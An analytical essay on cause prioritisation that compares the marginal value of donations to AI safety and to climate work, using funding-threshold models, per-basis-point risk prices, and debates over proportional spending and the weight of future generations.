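*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) divides Jones's recommended totals by an estimate of global safety spending in 2024, just over $100 million. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) It concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount. Even if the recommended totals were right, this wouldn't mean that the next dollar was unusually valuable, because, as with the aqueduct, the best total can be very large while the next dollar achieves nothing by itself.

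Governments and donors also have different alternatives to this spending. In Jones's model, a government's alternative is ordinary consumption, so it should keep spending as long as it can save a life for less than $10 million. A donor may have much better options. A commenter on the post points out that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of the government's threshold.

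Both can be right. With a 5% risk, optimal spending in the corrected model is 8% of GDP, yet the first dollar saves lives at roughly $200,000 each, counting everyone now alive. A donor who accepted that figure and cared only about people alive today would save 40 times as many lives by giving to GiveWell's charities. To prefer AI safety, the donor would need to value future generations or believe that the next project is far more effective than Jones assumes. Impatient_Longtermist replies to the commenter that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers using the values they already apply, not to rank causes for donors.

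### The price of a basis point

Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* tries to price the next project more directly. It distinguishes what a reduction in risk is worth from what a funder should pay for it. If saving a life is worth $5,000, then one basis point of extinction risk, equivalent to about 800,000 lives, is worth $4 billion. But a funder who can buy a basis point for $30 million elsewhere shouldn't pay $4 billion for one, just as someone who would get $6,000 of value from good headphones shouldn't pay $6,000 if they sell for $500.

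Sempere proposes three prices:

| Price per basis point | Basis | Use |
|---|---|---|
| About $5.4 million | Money available for reducing existential risk, divided by total risk | Fund anything cheaper enthusiastically |
| About $27 million (median) | Estimated past results of the AI safety community | Prefer projects that beat ordinary safety research |
| About $3 billion | The largest effort humanity could plausibly organise | Reject anything more expensive |

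The lowest price comes from dividing $3 billion to $15 billion of available money by a total risk of 7% to 30%. At that average price, the money would be just enough to remove all the risk. This makes the price a demanding standard, and it rises whenever new donors arrive. The calculation doesn't show whether projects at that price exist.

To estimate the highest price per basis point, Sempere imagines 10 million to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 each. With a middle value from each range, the project would cost about $32 trillion. If it reduced the risk from 100% to zero, each of the 10,000 basis points would cost about $3 billion. A project that costs more per basis point couldn't solve the whole problem even with the world's full support. Coefficient Giving's figure of $20 billion per basis point, mentioned in the discussion of climate change, is much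 higher but compatible with this estimate. Sempere explains that it marked the point at which reducing existential risk would still beat global health, not a good price for a funder with a limited budget.

The middle price comes closest to an estimate of what money buys. Sempere guesses that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and divides the community's cost by that reduction. For example, 2,000 people working for five years at $100,000 a year would have cost $1 billion, and if they had lowered the risk by 0.4%, each basis point (0.01%) would have cost $25 million. The full range is wide, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, because nobody has measured the reduction in risk. SoGive, the charity that commissioned the work, thought the community might have achieved more than Sempere assumed, and that each person might have cost more.

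The field could have increased AI risk. Sempere notes that people concerned about AI safety were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success drew less careful companies into the race. The estimate leaves this possibility out. It also measures the average value of past work, not the marginal value of more funding.

The median price of $27 million per basis point may no longer hold, because the field has grown recently. At that price, the $1.85 billion expected from philanthropists in 2026 would reduce existential risk by about 0.7 percentage points, more than a third of Sempere's highest estimate for everything the community had done before. Unless safety work has become much more effective, the next basis point probably costs well over $27 million.

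## How thresholds change the choice between AI risk and climate

Suppose climate work returns 5 units of good per dollar at any scale, and a complete fix for AI risk would be worth 2,000 billion units. Suppose also that the world has already spent $5 billion on that fix without success. These numbers are only illustrative. A flat return is a fair simplification for climate because the value of avoiding another tonne of emissions changes slowly.

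Whether AI or climate is the better use of money depends on what the fix will cost. Consider three possible beliefs about that:

- **Wide range.** The cost is log-uniform between $5 billion and $500 billion. The next dollar yields 2,000 / (5 × ln 100), or about 87 units.
- **Known cost.** The fix will cost exactly $100 billion. A small gift yields nothing by itself, but the remaining $95 billion would yield about 21 units per dollar.
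- **High minimum.** The cost is log-uniform between $50 billion and $500 billion. Even $20 billion yields nothing by itself, because it would raise the total to only $25 billion. The average cost is 450 / ln 10, or about $195 billion. A funder who keeps paying until the fix works therefore expects to spend another $190 billion, at a return of about 10.5 units per dollar.

A funder who can pay for the whole fix does better with AI than with climate under any of these beliefs, but one who can add just one more dollar does better with AI only if the range is wide.

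### Who is deciding and who else will pay

The table shows the expected units per dollar from AI for a small donor, a foundation with $20 billion, and a government. The government can spend as much as the fix needs and stop when it works, so its figure is per dollar it expects to spend. Either the funder is the only one left, or other funders continue and bring the total to between $60 billion and $140 billion, with every amount equally likely. Climate always yields 5 units per dollar.

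| Funder | Wide range | Known cost | High minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small donor, nobody else gives | 87: AI | 0: climate | 0: climate |
| Small donor, others continue | 4.6: climate, narrowly | 25: AI | 9.2: AI |
| Foundation, nobody else gives | 35: AI | 0: climate | 0: climate |
| Foundation, others continue | 4.2: climate, narrowly | 25: AI | 8.3: AI |
| Government, nobody else gives | 20: AI | 21: AI | 10.5: AI |
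| Government, others continue | 14: AI | 100: AI | 14: AI |

Money from other donors reverses every result for the small donor and the foundation. With the wide range, $100 billion from others would have a 65% chance of producing the fix without the extra dollar. If the cost is known, the same $100 billion brings the total close to the threshold, so each extra dollar has a 1-in-80-billion chance of being pivotal, which is worth 25 units.

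The known-cost result depends on the donor not knowing exactly how much others will give. If others are certain to stop at $60 billion, a small gift achieves nothing. If they are certain to reach $100 billion, the gift only saves them the same amount, and its value depends on what they do with that money. A small gift to AI risk beats one to climate if the others' total is equally likely to be anywhere in a range that includes $100 billion and is less than $400 billion wide.

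The two narrow wins for climate assume that the donor has to give now. Suppose the donor can instead wait until other funders stop at $100 billion. There is a 35% chance that the fix will still be missing, in which case the next dollar is worth about 12 units. Otherwise, the donor gives to climate. Waiting is worth about 7.6 units per dollar on average, which is more than giving to climate immediately, provided that late money is still useful.

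The government should choose AI in every case because it can provide enough money to reach the threshold. When the cost is known, the other funders have a 50% chance of falling short, by $20 billion on average. The government therefore expects to pay $10 billion for a 50% chance that its money determines whether the threshold is reached, a return of 100 units per dollar. But if its promise to cover the shortfall leads the others to stop giving, its return falls back to 21 units per dollar.

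With the high minimum, the return on AI spending reaches 5 units per dollar at about $68 billion, so a government or coalition can prefer AI without having the full $500 billion. A foundation with $20 billion can't reach $68 billion alone, but it can offer its money as a refundable pledge and give to climate if too few others join.

### The break-even condition

Let m be the good a dollar does in climate and V the value of the AI fix. Let ΔP be the amount by which a spending plan raises the chance of getting the fix, and C the plan's expected cost. AI is the better choice if the funder can carry out some plan for which

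V × ΔP / C > m

In words, the value of the fix times the increase in its chance of success (ΔP), divided by the expected cost (C), must be greater than what a dollar achieves in climate. For a small gift, ΔP/C is the chance per dollar that the gift causes the fix to succeed.

In the example, each dollar must raise the chance of success by more than 5 in 2,000 billion, or 1 in 400 billion. A $1 million gift must therefore raise it by more than 1 in 400,000. With the wide range and no other funders, a gift of that size raises it by about 1 in 23,000. The foundation's $20 billion would have to raise it by more than 5 percentage points.

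The next table shows how far each of two inputs would have to fall on its own for AI and climate to tie. It assumes that nobody else gives.

| Funder and cost | AI return in the example | Value of the fix at a tie | Chance that a fix is possible at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small donor, wide range | 87 | 115 billion units | 6% |
| Government, known cost | 21 | 475 billion units | 24% |
| Government, high minimum | 10.5 | 950 billion units | 66% |
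| Small donor, known cost or high minimum | 0 | None is high enough | None is high enough |

#### The value of the fix

A higher V doesn't make a lone small donor's gift more worthwhile if the gift has no chance of crossing the threshold. Growiec and Prettner calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that even at a 1% risk of catastrophe, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. This supports a high V and could persuade a government that can pay for the whole fix, but it isn't evidence that one more dollar would lower the risk.

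Lowering V matters most when the fix is expensive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the leading arguments for existential risk from AI may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. Someone who decides the risk is half as large should halve V. With the high minimum, the government's return then falls from 10.5 to about 5.3 units per dollar, barely above the return on climate. With the wide range, a lone small donor would still get 43 units per dollar.

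#### The chance that no fix exists

*AI Safety* (2024) argues that attempts to limit the damage from a destructive AI system may never overcome certain barriers, however much effort people put in, because such attempts must pass through fallible "bottlenecks". The argument does not apply to ordinary measures, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI system is about to spread.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that no amount of money will work. With the wide range, a lone funder should still start, because the next dollar is worth 43 units. But each failure is evidence that the problem is unsolvable, and the funder should give up when total spending reaches about $60 billion. With the high minimum, even a government should choose climate, because it would have to spend $45 billion before it had any chance of success, and failures before that point would not be evidence about whether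 a fix exists.

#### A deadline

If the field can usefully spend only $40 billion before dangerous AI arrives, no one can fund the known-cost or high-minimum fix in time, and all funders should choose climate in those cases. If the cost of the fix has the wide range, the deadline makes a small gift to AI risk more valuable, provided others will spend the rest of the $40 billion. An extra dollar at that level is worth about 11 units, compared with 4.6 when others were expected to spend around $100 billion.

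A deadline can also create a threshold. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator limits both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of any delay. In Gan's main scenario, the final AI model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all the computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

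This threshold comes from the two promises. A laboratory that manages only four halvings misses it but still lowers the risk, just as every tenth of a degree of avoided warming helps even if the world misses a temperature target. Gan also finds that doing safety research first and then resuming development could leave an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, even if the research is only just productive enough for that plan. The scenario relies on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

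Short AI timelines can affect climate's return too. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* disputes that an imminent AI revolution makes work on other causes pointless. In the example, suppose four-fifths of climate's benefits come after 2050, and there is a 25% chance that by then AI has either ended civilisation or made further emissions harmless. Climate's return would fall from 5 to 4 units per dollar, which would reverse its two narrow wins but none of the others.

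#### Climate's own lumps

A climate project close to completion can beat even the best AI figure for a lone donor. Suppose a clean steel plant returns the usual 5 units per dollar over its full cost of $1 billion, and other funders have already committed $950 million that they can't recover. If nobody else will provide the last $50 million, that money yields 5 billion units, or 100 per dollar. A donor who has that sum should finish the plant, although the next donor may do better with AI.

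A donor with only $1,000 can still do some good on climate even if some projects go unfinished, because many smaller options remain. A lone small donor to a $100 billion AI fix has no smaller option within that project.

### Should spending be proportional to risk?

In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee notes that the United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military, while AI alignment gets, by Lee's estimate, about $0.1 billion. Lee argues that anyone who accepts this 8,000-fold gap must believe that AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk. But in surveys, the median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity is 5% to 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters. Lee therefore wants a much larger alignment budget.

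The spending gap has since narrowed, and the $1.85 billion that philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026 would alone reduce it to about 430-fold. The same reasoning could apply to climate, which receives roughly 1,000 times as much as that. But the important premise, which Lee assumes in a footnote, is that equal percentage increases in spending reduce the two risks by similar percentages.

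Let R be the harm expected from a risk, S the present spending on it, and e the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Then

harm avoided by the next dollar = e × R / S

If effectiveness, e, is the same for both risks, the next dollar does equal good when spending is proportional to risk, as Lee wants; otherwise the right ratio of budgets changes. Jones derives a similar rule for AI, in which the best amount to spend depends on the size of the risk, the value of the lives at stake and e. In the scenarios he tests, e ranges from 0.06 to 0.70 at the recommended level of spending. If e differed that much between two causes, the right ratio of their budgets would change about twelvefold.

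Thresholds can make the difference far larger. In the example, raising AI spending by 10%, from $5 billion to $5.5 billion, has a 2% chance of producing the fix if its cost lies somewhere in the wide range and no chance if it has the known cost, even though the risk is equally large in both cases.

Lee replies that we rarely know enough to assume that more money would be useless. If there is a 50% chance that 10% more spending would cut AI risk by 10%, it should cut the risk by at least 5% on average, and halving the benefit hardly matters when the gap is a factor of 8,000. This is a good reply to someone who is merely unsure how to make AI safe. But it assumes that the next 10% has a fair chance of working, which someone who believes the funding threshold is high would deny.

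Commenters asked what the money would buy. Lee compares the situation to that of an army facing drone swarms that defeat every known defence. Such an army would presumably keep spending on research. Lee also suggests better security at AI laboratories, research grants, and a reserve to compensate workers and businesses if governments had to shut AI systems down. The argument for a larger budget depends on evidence that options like these would reduce the risk, because the 8,000-fold gap by itself only identifies an area to investigate.

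### Is the next climate dollar worth little because climate is well funded?

This argument works only if returns to climate spending diminish quickly and the $2 trillion already flowing to climate pays for the same kind of work as a donation. Both premises are weak, because the harm from each tonne of emissions changes slowly and most of the $2 trillion is investment that people expect to earn back.

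*Longtermists should take climate change very seriously* adds that even if AI safety is the more urgent field overall, some climate projects will still beat some AI projects. It suggests that donors look at work other climate funders avoid, such as research on geoengineering, nuclear power and the ways climate change might lead to war.

The cost of cutting the next tonne of emissions is a better guide to the value of a climate donation than total spending. Dan Stein, who directs the climate charity Giving Green, sees many opportunities to cut emissions for about $1 per tonne and says the organisation could make $100 million in grants in 2027 with its present staff. A critic replied that the models behind such figures are poorly validated and meet a lower standard of evidence than GiveWell's. If the true cost is $10 per tonne, the next dollar does a tenth as much good. That would be a reason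 to give less to climate, but it has little to do with the trillions invested in electric cars and power grids.

### Are small gifts to AI safety wasted?

A $1,000 donation to AI safety is not necessarily pointless just because the work is expected to cost tens of billions of dollars. In the example, the donation is pointless if the cost is known or has a high minimum and nobody else will give, but not if the cost could fall anywhere in the wide range, even though the average cost in that case is more than $100 billion. To conclude that giving is pointless, the donor would also need to be confident that no cheap solution exists, and that other people's money will stop well short of the threshold or go far past it.

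The argument also assumes that AI risk is a single problem. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who once thought that preventing misalignment would take deep new insights. He now thinks a list of about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove most of the problem.

Suppose each of the 40 measures costs $2.5 billion, for the same $100 billion total. If each removes a fortieth of the risk, each is worth 50 billion units, or 20 per dollar. The $20 billion foundation could pay for eight and should choose AI even if nobody else gives. If all 40 must be in place before any helps, the foundation should choose climate if it gives alone. Shlegeris's remark is about what would happen if people did everything on the list, so it doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth.

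A small donor would still need others to help pay for a $2.5 billion measure, but some measures may cost far less, and others may be nearly complete.

### The published case for AI

The best-known argument for putting AI first is that the risk is large and few people work on it. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on keeping advanced AI aligned and under control. 80,000 Hours expects climate change to be extremely damaging but unlikely to end civilisation. For example, even if warming cut world output by 30%, economic growth of 2.5% a year would make people about four times richer in 75 years.

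Halstead's *Climate change and longtermism* (2022) gives a more detailed version. He thinks the most likely warming on current policy is about 2.7°C, with a 5% chance of 4°C. He struggles to get the risk of extinction from the direct effects of warming above 1 in 100,000. His best guess for the indirect risk, mainly through wars between major powers, is also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. He concludes that AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war are more pressing "on the margin because they are so neglected".

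Halstead stresses that this advice is for individuals and takes everyone else's spending as given. He also wants governments and companies to spend more on climate. The advice relies on diminishing returns, so it fits the wide range well. A lone donor who believed in a high funding minimum could accept all of Halstead's risk estimates and still give to climate.

Other people estimate that the risks are higher. A commenter on *The most important climate change uncertainty* puts the chance that AI or biological threats will completely upend civilisation within 20 to 30 years at more than 20%, and considers climate change far less dangerous. A higher risk strengthens the case for funding work on AI risk only if money can reduce that risk.

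### The published case for climate

The strongest recent argument for climate giving compares it with global health. Rethink Priorities' *Can Climate Change Be More Cost-Effective than the Best GHD Interventions?* assumes that the best climate funds prevent a tonne of emissions for $0.50 to $3.50. Counting only deaths from heat and air pollution, it estimates that these funds save a life for about $10,000. The best global health grants save one for $1,600 to $2,550.

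Counting economic damage raises the estimated value of climate giving. Rethink Priorities puts it at around 800 on Coefficient Giving's scale, where the bar for global health was 2,000 and is now about 1,000. Including tipping points raises the estimate to 1,000. If warming also slows long-run economic growth, the estimate rises to between 2,000 and 5,000.

Stein (2026), in *New Research*, argues from these results that climate now competes with global health and that its position will improve. He expects a large increase in donations from employees of AI companies to use up the best opportunities in other popular causes, while most of those donors seem uninterested in climate. The small donor's result with the wide range shows how this could happen in AI safety too, since the value of the next dollar there fell from 87 units to 4.6 once others were expected to bring total funding to around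 $100 billion.

Ackva, who manages the Founders Pledge climate fund, replied that the estimate of harm per tonne is probably at least five times too high. The underlying study assumes that the world will still emit close to 20 billion tonnes a year in 2100 and that emissions will stay high long afterwards. Ackva finds this implausible for a richer world with cheap clean energy. The assumption raises the estimate because each tonne avoided today is counted as preventing damage in a much hotter future than the one he expects.

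Stein agreed that the emissions path was too pessimistic, but found that a more optimistic one lowered the standard estimate by only 15%. Ackva answered that this test used a 2% discount rate, which removes most of the damage after 2100, when the error matters most. Stein replied that the new estimate discounts later losses because future people will probably be richer. The size of the correction remains unsettled. Stein also reports that Coefficient Giving's own calculation stops counting damage around 2100 and implies a return of about 700 at $1 per tonne.

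Another commenter objected that Rethink Priorities counts the effect of climate damage on economic growth but not the similar effects of better health. One of its researchers agreed, but saw no strong evidence on whether health programmes raise or lower growth.

These figures allow a rough comparison between climate and AI, though none is a direct comparison. At $10,000 per life, saving 800,000 lives through climate giving, the equivalent of one basis point of extinction risk, would cost $8 billion. On Rethink Priorities' most favourable assumption about economic growth, climate giving would do as much good for less than $1 billion.

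At Sempere's median cost for past AI safety work, about $27 million per basis point of risk reduction, AI is a far better use of money than climate, and it would remain better even if the next basis point cost ten times as much. In Jones's baseline, the first basis point costs roughly $900 billion, and climate is far better. The two AI figures differ by a factor of more than 30,000, and neither gives any weight to future generations. Donors who disagree about AI and climate may therefore disagree mainly about how far money can reduce AI risk.

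### How much future generations count

How much weight we give future people can still decide a close comparison. 80,000 Hours points out that a war that killed everyone would be only about 1% worse for people alive today than one that killed 99% of them, but far worse if we count the generations who would never exist. At one generation per century, there could be a million generations over the next 100 million years. Counting them makes preventing extinction far more valuable, which favours work on AI risk if AI is much more likely than climate change to cause extinction.

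*Longtermists should take climate change very seriously* replies that climate harms can also last a very long time. It argues that improving future people's lives may matter more than making sure more people exist, and that even someone who rejects this view should give it some weight. It also warns that water shortages and migration could cause conflict between nuclear-armed countries in South Asia. One commenter expected the harms to people's quality of life to last much less than 1,000 years, and thought longtermists should tackle engineered pathogens and misaligned AI more directly.

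Peter Singer warns that viewing current problems through the lens of extinction "can shrink those problems to almost nothing" (quoted in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). But counting future people also raises the return on climate work. Rethink Priorities values lives equally no matter when they are lost, which is one reason its estimate of the harm per tonne of emissions is about eight times the standard estimate.

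In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to set this spending. They think the argument from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters wouldn't accept. Using published estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster over the next decade at about 1%, and argue that this risk alone justifies much more spending. Governments could still pay for some projects that mainly help future people, such as refuges, if citizens were willing to fund them.

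Even a modest concern for the future can change a government's decision. Jones considers a case in which concern for future people triples the value of avoiding catastrophe. In the corrected version of his baseline, this raises the return on the first dollar from about 41 cents to $1.23, so spending on AI risk becomes worthwhile. The same tripling would not change the decision of a lone donor facing a known $100 billion threshold.
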